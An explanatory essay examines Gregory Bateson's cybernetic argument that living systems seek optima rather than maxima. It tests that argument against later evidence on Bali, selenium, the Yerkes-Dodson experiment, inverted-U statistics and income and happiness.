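# Optimum, Not Maximum: Bateson's Case Against Maximizing Single Variables

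## Who was Bateson, and what did he take from cybernetics?

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English-born anthropologist who spent the second half of his career applying cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to minds, families and ecosystems. He believed that living systems need most things in moderate amounts, and that people damage these systems when they try to maximize a single quantity.

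Bateson's father, William, was one of the founders of modern genetics. Gregory took a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge in 1925 and then turned to anthropology. In their obituary, *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982), the anthropologists Robert Levy and Roy Rappaport write that he never settled in a university department of anthropology. He did fieldwork in New Guinea and, with his wife Margaret Mead, in Bali. He served in American intelligence during the Second World War and later studied schizophrenia, octopuses and porpoises. He made his case against maximizing mainly in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), a collection of essays, and *Mind and Nature* (1979), a shorter book that develops a connected argument.

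Bateson puzzled many of his colleagues. Levy and Rappaport, who admired him, say this was partly because he tended to go straight from very abstract principles to examples, linking them by analogy with little in between, and that he did so on purpose. As a result, his books use examples like steam engines and acrobats where a reader might want measurements, so most of the evidence for or against his ideas has to come from other people's work.

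Cybernetics added self-correction to Bateson's earlier account of how social interactions escalate. In the 1930s, among the Iatmul people of New Guinea, he had noticed exchanges that intensified themselves. One man's boasting provoked another's, which provoked more from the first. In other relationships, dominance encouraged submission, which encouraged further dominance. Bateson called this process schismogenesis and thought it could escalate until a relationship or a whole community broke down. He later wrote that at the time he had no idea that a circuit of causes might contain a link working in the opposite direction, and might therefore correct itself.

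He met that idea in 1942, at a conference of the Macy Foundation, an American medical charity. Bateson remembered two of the participants, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the engineer Julian Bigelow, "talking excitedly about 'feedback.'" After the war he went to the foundation to ask for a conference on the subject and learned that it had just arranged one, with McCulloch as chair. He joined what became the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics, along with the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson. He said his debt to them was evident in everything he had written since.

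### Feedback that corrects and feedback that amplifies

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change travel around a closed chain of causes and act on the thing that changed. Bateson used the usual example of a household thermostat. When the room cools past a lower threshold, a bending strip of metal closes a switch and the furnace turns on. When the room warms past an upper threshold, the strip opens the switch and the furnace turns off. More warmth leads to less heating, and that one inverse link makes the whole loop self-correcting.

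The temperature swings between the two thresholds rather than settling at the chosen value, and the resident can shift both thresholds by turning a knob. Bateson pointed out that the resident's sense of "too cold" also changes, after a hard winter outdoors or some years in the tropics. The slow feedback loop that changes the resident's sense of cold therefore adjusts the target of the faster loop that controls the temperature.

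A growing debt is an example of the other kind of feedback, which engineers call positive feedback. Suppose someone borrows 1,000 dollars at 10 percent a year and pays nothing back. The first year adds 100 dollars of interest and the second adds 110, because interest also accrues on the unpaid interest. The debt passes 2,000 dollars in the eighth year and reaches about 10,800 after twenty-five years. More debt leads to more interest, which leads to more debt. Bateson usually called this kind of feedback "regenerative", and he called the resulting growth a runaway.

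A single multiplier describes both cases in simplified form. Let *e* be the quantity that travels round the loop: the size of the debt, or the gap between the room's temperature and its target. Each trip round the loop multiplies it by some number *g*, so that after *n* trips

*e*ₙ = *g*ⁿ × *e*₀.

For the debt, *g* is 1.1, and the quantity grows without limit. For a heating system that removes half of any error on each trip, *g* is 0.5, and a room 4 degrees too cold is then 2 degrees too cold, then 1. (A real thermostat, which can only switch on or off, is cruder than this.)

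The inverse link does not guarantee stability. If the heating system corrects by two and a half times the error, *g* becomes −1.5. A room 4 degrees too cold is next 6 degrees too hot, then 9 degrees too cold. Nineteenth-century engineers had the same problem with the steam engine's governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outward as the engine speeds up and so reduce its fuel. As Bateson tells the story, some engines with governors ran away and others oscillated more and more widely. The engineers took the problem to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who found that they had not accounted for time. A correction reaches the flywheel some moments after the load that made it necessary, and by then the error has changed.

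A device that responds only to its own errors always responds late. W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist whose work Bateson drew on most heavily for his picture of living systems, explained this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with the example of a heated water bath. When someone approaches with a cold flask, the bath's thermostat cannot react until the flask is in the bath and the water has begun to cool.

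Runaways eventually end, as when a debtor defaults or an engine flies apart. Bateson worried more about runaways that are stopped before collapse by something that is itself harmful. If only starvation limits a population, the survivors are half-starved and have overgrazed their land, perhaps damaging it permanently. He thought that sound biological controls act earlier, on a signal that does little damage. Breathing, for instance, speeds up when carbon dioxide builds up, well before oxygen runs dangerously low, so a diver who learns to ignore the urge to breathe may run dangerously short of oxygen.

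In Bateson's account, every living system contains parts that would grow exponentially if left alone. A species that could not produce more young than it had parents would die out, so every surviving species has this capacity, and predators, disease and competition normally hold it in check. Bateson did not oppose growth as such, but he saw danger in disabling these checks. If someone kills the thrushes in a wood, he said, other parts of the balance will run along exponential curves until they reach some new stopping place.

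In a paper for a 1968 conference, he extended the point to companies, political parties, unions and nations, which he called "self-maximizing entities". He observed that a board member is supposed to think only about the company's purposes, leaving out the wider judgment that might restrain it. Fortunately, he added, nobody does this perfectly.

### Linked variables and limits of tolerance

A variable is any quantity in a system that can change, such as body temperature, population or timber yield. Following Ashby, Bateson described every living system as a set of linked variables, each with an upper and a lower limit of tolerance. A variable can move freely between its limits, but if it passes either one, discomfort follows, then illness and finally death. Human body temperature, for example, normally stays near 37 degrees Celsius, and a departure of several degrees in either direction can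 kill.

The links between variables matter as much as their limits. When a person shivers in the cold, the muscles give off heat but burn sugar, and the liver releases more from its stores. These changes help keep body temperature steady. Ashby gave a simpler example of a driver on a winding lane. The steering wheel turns constantly while the car's distance from the verge hardly changes, but that distance would not stay steady if the wheel were clamped. An observer could describe the same trip as full of movement or as steady, depending on which variable he watched.

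Bateson made this a general rule that a system keeps one variable constant by changing others. The changes can spread widely, because the variables that change may have controls of their own, which then affect still more variables. His social example was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. In his account, society reacted to keep the supply of alcohol steady. That reaction created bootleggers, and the effort to control them changed the police. By the time repeal was proposed, the bootleggers and possibly the police had reasons to want the ban to continue. The example illustrates the rule, but Bateson gave no figures to show that the supply of alcohol stayed steady.

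Two features of Ashby's scheme affect what Bateson could build from it. The first is that the goal comes from outside the scheme. Ashby wrote that anyone designing a regulator must first know which variables are essential and which of their states are acceptable. For example, a cat must stay dry but a fish must stay wet, and one storeroom has to be hot while another has to be cold. The theory explains how a system might stay within its limits, but biology or somebody's choice determines where those limits lie.

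The other is that a set of acceptable values need not contain a best one. A water bath that has to stay between 36 and 37 degrees works equally well anywhere in that range. Knowing that both too little and too much cause trouble is therefore not enough to show whether one amount in the middle is best or a wide range of amounts is fine. Bateson also did not prove that every variable has two limits. He introduced the idea with the words "I assume", and a good with a lower limit but no upper one would be an exception.

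Four terms make Bateson's argument easier to state, though he did not always use them. Homeostasis means keeping a variable near a set value by correcting departures from it. An objective is the quantity to be increased, whether by an agent, a manager or a training process. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the available option that raises its objective the most, so no amount is ever enough. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants, as an exam score is for what a pupil has learned.

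A thermostat shows the difference between homeostasis and maximizing. When set to 20 degrees, it shuts off the furnace soon after the room reaches that temperature. A device that maximized room temperature would keep the furnace burning until the fuel ran out.

### Two separate claims

Bateson's case against maximizing combines two claims that he often did not distinguish. The first is that anything a living system needs has an optimum amount, and both less and more are worse. He allowed no exceptions to this in biology.

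Bateson's other claim is about flexibility, by which he meant a system's uncommitted potential for change. Holding one variable at an extreme restricts the variables linked to it, because they can no longer move without pushing it past its limit. A system has only a limited amount of flexibility, which he called its budget of flexibility. Bateson thought that civilizations could destroy themselves by using it up, and that the danger was greatest when people chose what to do "in order to maximize single variables".

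Either claim could be true without the other. Salt in a soup, for example, has an optimum, since too much ruins the dish. But oversalting leaves the other variables free to change, and the cook can still adjust the heat or add more vegetables.

Suppose a farm can sell any quantity of grain at a fixed price. Grain then has no optimum amount, because each additional ton is worth as much to the farmer as the last. But to get the largest possible harvest, the farmer plants every field with the same high-yielding variety, leaves nothing fallow and commits all the water in the reservoir. When a drought or a new crop disease arrives, the farm has no spare land, spare water or second variety to fall back on. The harm comes from giving up these reserves to maximize the yield, not from the abundance of grain.

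One could fairly say that grain does have an optimum if the farmer counts the lost reserves against the harvest. The flexibility claim then becomes one explanation of why goods have optima. The two claims stay independent only if "too much" refers to what the good itself does to the system, as with a vitamin overdose, and not to what the system gave up to get it. Bateson did not always make clear which he meant.

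The two claims also need different evidence. To test for an optimum, a researcher can vary the amount of one good under steady conditions and see whether the organism or society does worse at the high end. Lost flexibility may not show under steady conditions. The farm could have record harvests every year until the rain failed, so to test fairly for lost flexibility, a researcher has to follow the system through a disturbance and compare it with a similar system that had reserves.

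## Why did Bateson say that living things seek optima, not maxima?

Bateson began to doubt that living things maximize when he worked with Mead on Bali in the late 1930s. He looked there for schismogenesis, which he had found among the Iatmul and had come to suspect people everywhere were prone to, but he saw almost none among adults. He tried to explain why in *Bali: The Value System of a Steady State* (1949). He returned to the subject in a 1971 essay on alcoholism and again in *Mind and Nature* (1979), each time broadening the claim, which went from covering mammals and one island to covering everything that is good for any organism.

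### Players and mammals

Bateson wrote in 1949 that social scientists usually assume people try to maximize something. Economists assumed that people maximize value, and his own theory of schismogenesis had tacitly assumed that they maximize prestige, self-esteem or even submissiveness. He found the purest version of this assumption in the theory of games that von Neumann had developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The players in these games care only about money, and they value each extra unit as much as the last. They are clever enough to solve any problem that arises in the game. Every game ends after a finite number of moves, and a player can keep losing forever without dying or getting bored.

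People differ from these players in all those ways, but Bateson based his argument on their values and on the possibility of death. A mammal needs many things, such as calcium, vitamins, amino acids and oxygen, and none of these can replace another. It has to keep every supply "within tolerable limits" rather than get as much as it can, because too much may do as much harm as too little.

A player, then, tries to make one number as large as possible, while a mammal has to satisfy a whole list of conditions:

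*L*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *U*ᵢ for every supply *i*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the amount of the supply, and *L*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are its lower and upper limits. A surplus of one supply does not make up for a shortage of another, so an animal with plenty of calcium and no oxygen still suffocates. That would be true even without upper limits. The idea that more is always better is wrong only because of the upper limits, and Bateson gave no figures for them in 1949.

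The possibility of death can make the best average result a bad goal. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake all his money on a bet that triples it half the time and otherwise loses it. Each bet multiplies his average holding by 1.5, so if he cares only about the average, he should accept every time. After ten bets the average is about 58 times the original stake, but he has only one chance in 1,024 of having any money left. If going broke means starving, he has good reason to stop early.

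### The Balinese evidence

In Bateson's account, Balinese villagers were careful with small sums and lavish with large ones. They saved until they could afford a ceremony, spent the money on it and started again. He compared this to what engineers call a relaxation oscillation, in which something builds up slowly to a threshold and then discharges, like a cistern that fills and flushes. A few Balinese tried to increase their wealth steadily, and their neighbors partly disliked them and partly thought them odd.

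The village treasury followed the rule that "the village does not lose." If the village sold an animal from its herd, it would not accept less than it had paid. Bateson pointed out that this rule set a minimum and did not require the village to get as much money as possible.

Rank and quarrels worked in a similar way. A man could lose his membership in the village hierarchy, but if he was accepted back he returned to his old place, and he could not compete for a better one. Two men who had quarreled could register the quarrel with the local representative of the Rajah, the regional ruler, and agree that whichever spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering. Nobody tried to reconcile them. Bateson thought the arrangement kept their hostility at its existing level.

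Bateson found that the Balinese did seem to maximize one quantity, the size of a village fine. Most fines started very small but rose steeply if the offender delayed. If he seemed to be defying the village, it raised the fine to an enormous sum and expelled him until he gave in. The village might then excuse part of what he owed, which makes the exception look doubtful, since a village that wanted as much money as possible would have collected the whole sum. The village acted more like a thermostat, raising the fine until the offender gave in and then lowering it.

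These examples describe Balinese people who do not maximize, but none shows that too much of anything harmed them. A treasury that never sells at a loss can grow forever. A family that stops saving once it can pay for a ceremony has enough, but more money might not have harmed it. Bateson relied on physiology for the idea that excess is harmful.

Bateson still had to explain why other people chase money or prestige if mammals naturally have many separate needs. He argued that competition reduces many values to a few simple ones of which more is always better, provided that people recognize the situation as competitive. He said this happens "inevitably" but did not explain how. One plausible reason is that competitors need a common measure. Two families can both have a comfortable house, but if each wants the biggest house in the street, no size is big enough, and both may neglect whatever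 does not add to the size.

To show how a society might restrain such contests, Bateson imagined a game in which players can go bankrupt and an umpire tries to prevent it by changing the rules or the odds. The umpire is in more or less constant conflict with the players. Bateson then replaced him with a village council of the players. They go on competing in daily life, but in council they keep any one quantity from growing so large that it does irreversible damage. He took the idea of limiting quantities in this way from a 1945 paper by Ashby.

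Bateson thought Bali went further, because Balinese upbringing made people want steadiness outside the council too. A mother would start a playful exchange with her child, then let her attention wander just as the child became excited. The child learned from this to distrust rising excitement. Bateson also saw a preoccupation with balance in many of the 1,200 carvings he and Mead had collected, though he admitted this was a subjective, Western judgment. He suggested that the Balinese might be maximizing stability, but only in a very metaphorical sense.

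### A redwood forest and Alcoholics Anonymous

*The Cybernetics of "Self"* (1971), Bateson's essay on alcoholism and Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), extended the claim from mammals to whole ecosystems. Bateson thought the drinker keeps trying to win a contest with the bottle, and he admired AA for persuading drinkers to give up the contest. But he noted that AA tries to maximize a single purpose, carrying its message to alcoholics who want it. In this respect he thought it "no more sophisticated than General Motors".

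Bateson contrasted AA with a redwood forest. He wrote that the forest as a whole is not organized to maximize any one variable at the expense of the others. It "works toward optima, not maxima", and "too much of anything is toxic".

This claim is stronger than the one he made in 1949, when he said only that too much *may* be as harmful as too little, and he offered no measurements to support it. It is also harder to apply to a forest than to an animal. A mammal regulates its own temperature and dies as a whole, but it is hard to say what a forest needs or how much would be too much for it. Each redwood competes with its neighbors for light, and Bateson held that every species would multiply exponentially if nothing stopped it. Perhaps the forest maximizes nothing only because its members limit each other's growth. If so, Bateson's description of the forest could be accurate even though no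 particular amount of anything was best for it.

Bateson defended AA's single purpose because it is directed outward. He said AA maximizes a kind of service, not dominance. The organization also limits itself by staying out of politics and religious controversy and by asking members not to use their membership for publicity. These are reasonable grounds for treating AA differently from a car company, but they fit poorly with his remark about the forest, because if too much of anything is toxic, too much service should be toxic as well.

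### Calcium and money

Bateson stated the claim in its most general form in *Mind and Nature*, under the heading that biology contains no monotone values, meaning values whose curves only rise or only fall. He said that no desirable thing is always better in larger amounts. Each has an optimum amount. Less than that leaves an organism deprived, and more than that is toxic. His examples include calcium, oxygen, food, sex, entertainment and psychotherapy. He even thought that a relationship needs some conflict, since one with none is dull and one with too much is toxic.

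Taken literally, the heading is too broad. The body has no use for lead, so less lead is always better, and that too is a monotone value. A more serious problem is that Bateson had changed his claim without saying so or arguing for the change. In 1949 he claimed only that a mammal had to keep each supply within limits, but here he claimed that each supply had one best amount.

Bateson made an exception for money, because people are supposed to prefer more of it however much they have, as in preferring 1,001 dollars to 1,000. He called this way of thinking "antibiological", although he observed that living things can learn it. He also suspected that money might become toxic to its owner beyond some point. If so, money would have an optimum too, and only people's beliefs about it would be an exception.

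Bateson described money as "transitively valued", which confuses transitivity with more always being better. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who prefers a moderate dose of calcium to a large one, and a large one to none, can have transitive preferences and still think there is a best dose.

Bateson's comparison between money and calcium is also not quite fair. Swallowing too much calcium is harmful, but keeping a large jar of it in the cupboard is not. Money in the bank is more like the jar. Its owner can exchange it for whatever he lacks, so he may reasonably want more of it even when he has enough of any particular thing it buys. Even if every good had an optimum, extra money would do no harm as long as the owner was free to leave it unspent.

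Bateson's objection is stronger against pursuing money than against having it, because someone for whom no amount is enough never gets a signal to stop. His friend Rappaport took up the social side of this in his last book. According to Guddemi (2009), in *The Ecology of the Anthropological Mind*, Rappaport argued that the "dissolving force of money", combined with a secular preference for fact, produces a deeply unsatisfying society that is likely to degrade the ecosystems it depends on.

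### The double-size horse

Bateson illustrated the harm of excess with a fable about size. An imaginary geneticist, Dr. P. U. Posif, wins a Nobel Prize for creating a cart horse twice as long, high and thick as an ordinary Clydesdale. By the time the public sees the horse, it cannot stand up.

The reason is geometrical. If an animal becomes *k* times larger in every direction and keeps its shape, its areas grow by *k*² and its volume by *k*³. Posif's horse, with *k* equal to 2, weighs eight times as much as a normal horse. The strength of a leg bone depends on the area of its cross-section, which is only four times larger. The load on each square centimeter of bone is therefore

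*k*³ ÷ *k*² = 8 ÷ 4 = 2

times the normal load. Posif hangs the horse in a wheeled box with springs that carry half its weight, which brings the load on its bones back to normal.

The horse has the same trouble with breathing and eating. It has to pull air for a body eight times as heavy through a windpipe with only four times the normal area, and push eight times the food down a gullet that has also grown only fourfold. Cooling is a bigger problem. If the horse produces eight times the heat, twice as much has to pass through each patch of skin. The skin and fat are also twice as thick, so the temperature difference across them would have to be four times the normal one. Posif's staff keep the animal alive by hosing it with water.

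Shrinking the horse causes the opposite problem. A half-size horse has an eighth of the weight but a quarter of the skin, and its insulation is half as thick. For its weight, it would lose heat about four times as fast as a normal horse. By this arithmetic, size has both an upper and a lower limit, but only if the animal keeps the same shape and physiology.

Real animals do not have to keep the same proportions at every size. Bateson wrote that a harbor porpoise about three feet long, with an inch of blubber, keeps a comfortable heat balance in Arctic water. A big whale is about ten times as long and has nearly twelve inches of blubber. By the reasoning that explained why the horse overheated, the whale would need a temperature difference across its blubber about 120 times the porpoise's, which is impossible. Bateson called the whale's heat budget "totally mysterious" and guessed that whales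 send warm blood to their fins and tail flukes to cool it. He also noted that an oak grows thicker as it grows taller, while a coconut palm hardly thickens and eventually becomes too unstable to stand.

The fable therefore shows that a given design has a best size, and that a different design may have a different one. Anyone who uses the fable to argue that a city or company has grown too large has to explain why its shape cannot change as well. Bateson also drew a lesson about timing. Traffic can grow for years with no visible effect on the roads until it passes a threshold and jams. Similarly, the load on a horse's bones rises smoothly with the horse's size, but a bone breaks suddenly.

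### Was Bateson right about Bali?

Bateson's 1949 essay has had a long influence. *Ethnicity and Violence in Bali* (2020) names it among the most prominent accounts of Bali as peaceful, harmonious and apolitical. Later scholars have disputed the essay's psychology and its history.

In *The Balinese People* (1992), the psychiatrists Gordon Jensen and Luh Ketut Suryani, who is Balinese, criticized the psychology in Bateson and Mead's photographic study *Balinese Character* (1942). That study is the main source for the essay's account of childhood. According to the summary in Steinmayer's *Wrong views of the Balinese corrected* (1992), Jensen and Suryani argued that Bateson and Mead arrived with a thesis to prove and had no formal training in psychology. They said the two had studied Bayung Gede, a poor, remote mountain village where people had seen few outsiders, and had mistaken the villagers'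 awkwardness for the character of a whole people. They also said that Bateson and Mead mistook the effects of parasites and disease in children for apathy, and never asked the Balinese to explain their own behavior.

That last criticism is too strong for the 1949 essay. Bateson reported asking villagers what would happen if a poor man refused to pay for a required ceremony. They told him that nobody ever had, and that if somebody did, nobody would go through the ceremony again.

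Like Bateson, Jensen and Suryani found that the Balinese prize harmony between people and have ways of maintaining it. They explained what Bateson and Mead had taken for a lack of emotion as a technique for managing difficult feelings. If they are right, Bateson's theory about teasing mothers fails, but his observation that the Balinese try to stop conflicts from building up may still be correct.

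Geoffrey Robinson's history of political violence on the island, *The Dark Side of Paradise* (1995), is stronger evidence against the essay. According to Witton's *Bali's other face* (1997), Robinson shows that the Dutch colonial government, which feared communism and nationalism in the 1920s, restored some "traditional" practices and created others. It also restored the old ruling families, many of them despotic. Dutch policy caused poverty, landlessness and violence.

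Bateson arrived in the following decade and described an economy of plenty in which nobody was in danger of starving. He treated the fixed ranks and the Rajah's register of quarrels as parts of a culture that kept itself in balance, though some of that steadiness may have come from the colonial government. He also mentioned in his essay a Balinese kingdom that set out to conquer the neighboring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century. He supposed its people had a very different psychology of warfare, but said nobody had investigated it.

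In late 1965, after a failed coup in Jakarta, a massacre of communists and supposed communists reached Bali. *Traces of '65* (1998) puts the island's death toll at about 100,000. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, quoted in *Professional Blindness And Missing The Mark*, put it at 40,000 to 80,000 in two weeks, or 2 to 4 percent of a population of about two million.

The killings are weaker evidence about Balinese culture than these numbers might suggest. *Professional Blindness And Missing The Mark* cites work by Robinson and the historian John Roosa showing that the army orchestrated the killings as it moved east through Java to Bali. But Robinson also found deep divisions of class, caste and ideology that went back to colonial times. Bateson's claim that Balinese society was built to "preclude competitive interaction" cannot be true of the island Robinson describes.

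Even if Bateson was wrong about Bali, his points about calcium, oxygen and the horse are unaffected. A village anywhere can still adopt a rule that sets a floor instead of a maximum, even if the Balinese did not. But he would lose his only example of a whole society in which hardly anyone maximizes wealth or prestige. He needed that example to argue that competition imposes such goals on people who would not otherwise have them.

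Even if Bateson's description of Bali had been accurate, it would not have shown that the Balinese were better off for not maximizing, because he did not compare their health or happiness with anyone else's. The fact that a mammal can have too much oxygen is also no evidence that a person can have too much prestige. Finding that out would require measuring how prestige affects people.

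## When does more of a good thing do harm?

Bateson never said how much of a good thing is toxic. Other researchers have looked for these turning points in nutrients, electric shocks, virtues and incomes, and have found fewer than he would have expected.

### Selenium, oxygen and poisons

Selenium, a mineral that people get mainly from grain, meat and fish, fits Bateson's claim well. *Selenium*, a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, gives doses that are too low and too high. In parts of China with little selenium in the soil, adults took in no more than 10 micrograms a day, and some people developed Keshan disease, which damages the heart muscle. Adults need at least 20 micrograms a day to protect against it, and the recommended amount is 55.

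People who take in far too much selenium for a long time lose their hair and nails, and their breath smells of garlic. American experts set the upper limit for adults at 400 micrograms a day, while a European panel chose 255 in 2023. The experts consider these amounts unlikely to do harm, so harm may begin somewhat higher. In 2008, 201 people had severe reactions to a liquid supplement that contained 200 times as much selenium as its label stated.

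Between the two extremes, extra selenium seems to make little difference. The body excretes most of the surplus in urine, and supplements raise the levels of two important selenium proteins only in people who were short of the mineral. A trial of 35,533 men tested whether an extra 200 micrograms a day would prevent prostate cancer, but the researchers stopped it after five and a half years because they saw no benefit. A later analysis did find more high-grade prostate cancer among men who already had plenty of selenium, so the safe range may be narrower for some people. But a narrower range is still a range, which supports Bateson's 1949 claim that a mammal has to keep each supply between two limits. The evidence gives less support to his later claim that each supply has one best amount.

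Oxygen also has two limits. Air is about 21 percent oxygen. People who breathe pure oxygen at normal pressure for a day or so tend to develop a cough and chest pain, and divers who breathe it at depth can have convulsions.

Some toxicologists go further than Bateson and find a best dose even for poisons. They call it hormesis when a small dose of something harmful, such as radiation or a pesticide, does some good. The American toxicologist Edward Calabrese has long argued that hormesis is common enough that governments should change how they regulate chemicals. His critics accept that it occurs in some experiments but object to treating it as a general rule. A dose that lowers the rate of one tumor may raise the rate of another, and the reported benefits are often so small that they are hard to tell from chance. Health agencies have also found no safe level of lead in children's blood, whereas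 lead would have a best dose above zero if hormesis were universal.

### Forty mice and a law about stress

Psychology textbooks often teach that people perform best under moderate stress, an idea they trace to an experiment on mice. Yerkes and Dodson (1908) studied how the strength of an electric shock affects the speed of learning in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*. A mouse had to choose between a white box and a black one, and it got a shock if it began to enter the black one. It took ten tests every morning until it had made no mistakes for three days in a row. The experimenters expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks became injurious.

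They trained forty mice and varied the task's difficulty by changing how much the two boxes differed in brightness. The shock strengths are in the experimenters' own units.

| Task | Shock strengths tried | Range of shocks | Mice per strength | Fastest learning at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 135 to 420 | 4 | 420 |
| Medium | 3 | about 125 to 500 | 4 | about 300 |
| Hard | 4 | 135 to 420 | 2 | 195 |

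A shock of middle strength worked best in the medium and hard tasks, but the strongest shock worked best in the easy task. Yerkes and Dodson were confident that a strong enough shock would slow learning in the easy task too, but they stopped at 420 units to avoid injuring the animals. The strongest shock in the medium task, which had slowed learning, was about 500 units, so they never tested one that strong in the easy task.

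The samples were tiny. Yerkes and Dodson based the curve for the hard task on two mice per shock strength, although they called that result conclusive. They were more careful about the medium task, admitting that they had tried only three strengths and might have missed the best one. They also planned to repeat the work with other animals before relying on it.

The popular version of the "Yerkes-Dodson law" is a single hump-shaped curve of performance against arousal, but the 1908 experiment measured neither. *Yerkes-Dodson* (Teigen, 1994) traces how researchers and textbook authors changed the law over the decades. They replaced shocks with drive, anxiety or stress, and learning with performance of almost any kind. Some also left out the difficulty of the task, which removed the one condition in which Yerkes and Dodson had found no hump.

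Moderate stress may still be best for some kinds of work, but these mice are poor evidence for it. They are also weak evidence for Bateson's argument, because a mouse doesn't need electric shocks. The shock was "best" only for the experimenters' purpose of making the mouse learn quickly.

### Can people have too much virtue?

In *Too Much Of A Good Thing* (2011), the psychologists Adam Grant and Barry Schwartz made a claim about people that is very close to Bateson's. They argued that the effects of good traits and experiences often turn negative at high levels, and that psychologists had paid too little attention to this. They recommended Aristotle's view that a virtue lies between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness.

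Their explanation is that every good thing has costs as well as benefits. If *B*(*x*) is the benefit of an amount *x* and *C*(*x*) is its cost, the net effect is

*N*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) − *C*(*x*).

The net effect peaks where one more unit adds as much harm as benefit. Suppose that volunteering for *x* hours a week brings 12√*x* units of satisfaction and causes *x* units of tiredness. Someone who volunteers for 25 hours has a net gain of 60 − 25 = 35 units. The net gain peaks at 36 units, at 36 hours, and falls back to 35 at 49 hours.

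This example has a real peak, but a survey could easily miss it. If nobody surveyed volunteered for more than 25 hours, the data would only rise. Even if some people volunteered for 49 hours, the researchers would have to detect a one-unit drop. A defender of Bateson can therefore always say that the peak lies just beyond the data, but then no evidence could count against the claim. So the claim is only worth testing over amounts that people actually reach.

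Self-control is a good test of whether more of a good thing does harm, since some psychologists consider it the virtue that makes all the others possible. Grant and Schwartz suggested that people with too much self-control might regulate themselves when they don't need to, and so lead rigid, bland lives. Wiese et al. (2019), in *Too much of a good thing*, tested whether very high self-control goes with lower well-being and found little sign that it does. People with more self-control generally felt better about their lives, even near the top of the scale.

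### Peaks that are not in the data

Researchers can also find a peak where none exists. The usual way to look for one is to fit a quadratic curve,

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²,

and to report an inverted U if *c* is reliably below zero. The trouble is that any quadratic with a negative *c* has to turn down somewhere, whether or not the data do.

Suppose that five groups of students practice for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours a day and score 0, 8, 9, 10 and 11 points on a test. Every extra hour helps. The quadratic that best fits these scores by least squares is *y* = 0.8 + 6.4*x* − *x*². It predicts scores of 0.8, 6.2, 9.6, 11.0 and 10.4, with a peak at 3.2 hours. A teacher who trusted the curve would tell students to stop practicing after 3.2 hours, although the students who practiced for four hours did best. The curve turns down because the first hour helps much more than the later ones. To fit that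 pattern, the quadratic has to flatten quickly, and a quadratic that flattens quickly soon starts to fall.

Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist, showed in *Two Lines* (2018) that in some situations this method finds a false U every time. This can happen, for example, when *y* is the logarithm of *x*, even though a logarithm always rises. In *With or Without U* (2010), the economists Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum had already objected to the usual test, but Simonsohn pointed out that their replacement still depends on the true curve being quadratic.

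His own test checks directly whether the outcome rises and then falls. The current software, *twolines*, fits a flexible curve to the data and finds its highest point away from the ends. It uses that point to split the data into low and high values of *x*, then moves the split to give more data to the side with the weaker evidence, a step Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood". Finally, it fits a separate straight line to each side. The data show an inverted U only if the left line rises, the right line falls, and both slopes are too steep to be explained by chance. The lines do not have to meet or follow the data closely, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. In the example of the students, neither line would fall.

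Published claims have had mixed results. Nelson and Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, tried an early version of the test on a study of whether sports teams can have too much talent. The basketball result passed, with teams that had more top players winning more games up to a point and fewer beyond it. The original study had reported the same pattern in soccer, but there the second line did not reliably fall. The study had predicted no reversal in baseball, and the test found none. The well-known economics finding that industries innovate most when competition is moderate also passed.

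The test may have missed a real decline in the soccer data. The 2014 version split the data at the peak of the fitted quadratic, and *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) found that this was the worst of several ways of splitting the data for detecting true reversals.

In a more recent case, researchers reported that people are most creative when they use AI moderately. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalyzed part of their evidence, a survey in which 188 workers rated their own AI use from 1 to 7 and supervisors rated the workers' creativity. The quadratic curve the researchers fitted peaked at 4.5. But 38 percent of the workers rated their use below 2, and fewer than 10 percent rated it 6 or higher, so the curve depended mostly on people who hardly used AI. When Simonsohn left out the lightest users but kept the heaviest, the apparent decline in creativity among the heaviest users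 disappeared. The two-lines test found no reliable decline either. Heavy use might still make people less creative, but this survey isn't good evidence that it does.

### Does money make its owner unhappy?

Psychologists have collected a great deal of data that bear on Bateson's suspicion that too much money is toxic to its owner.

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. People with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, with no sign of a limit. Their daily feelings also improved with income, but only up to about 75,000 dollars a year. Above that, daily feelings neither improved nor worsened as income rose. Kahneman and Deaton thought it likely that some negative effects of higher income balance the extra pleasures it can buy. If so, these negative effects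 grow with income, as Bateson's idea requires, but the study did not find them growing enough to make richer people less happy.

Even the leveling off turned out to be partly a result of the questions. The survey asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt emotions such as happiness or sadness during much of the previous day. Most people gave the happiest possible answer at every income, which left little room for richer people to score higher. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) instead used phone prompts at random moments to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt on a continuous scale. The 1.7 million answers showed no plateau, and happiness rose with the logarithm of income almost exactly as steeply above 80,000 dollars as below it.

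A logarithmic rise means that each doubling of income goes with the same gain in happiness, so going from 50,000 to 100,000 dollars is worth as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. An extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who earns 200,000 dollars as to someone who earns 50,000. The returns diminish strongly, but happiness keeps rising with income.

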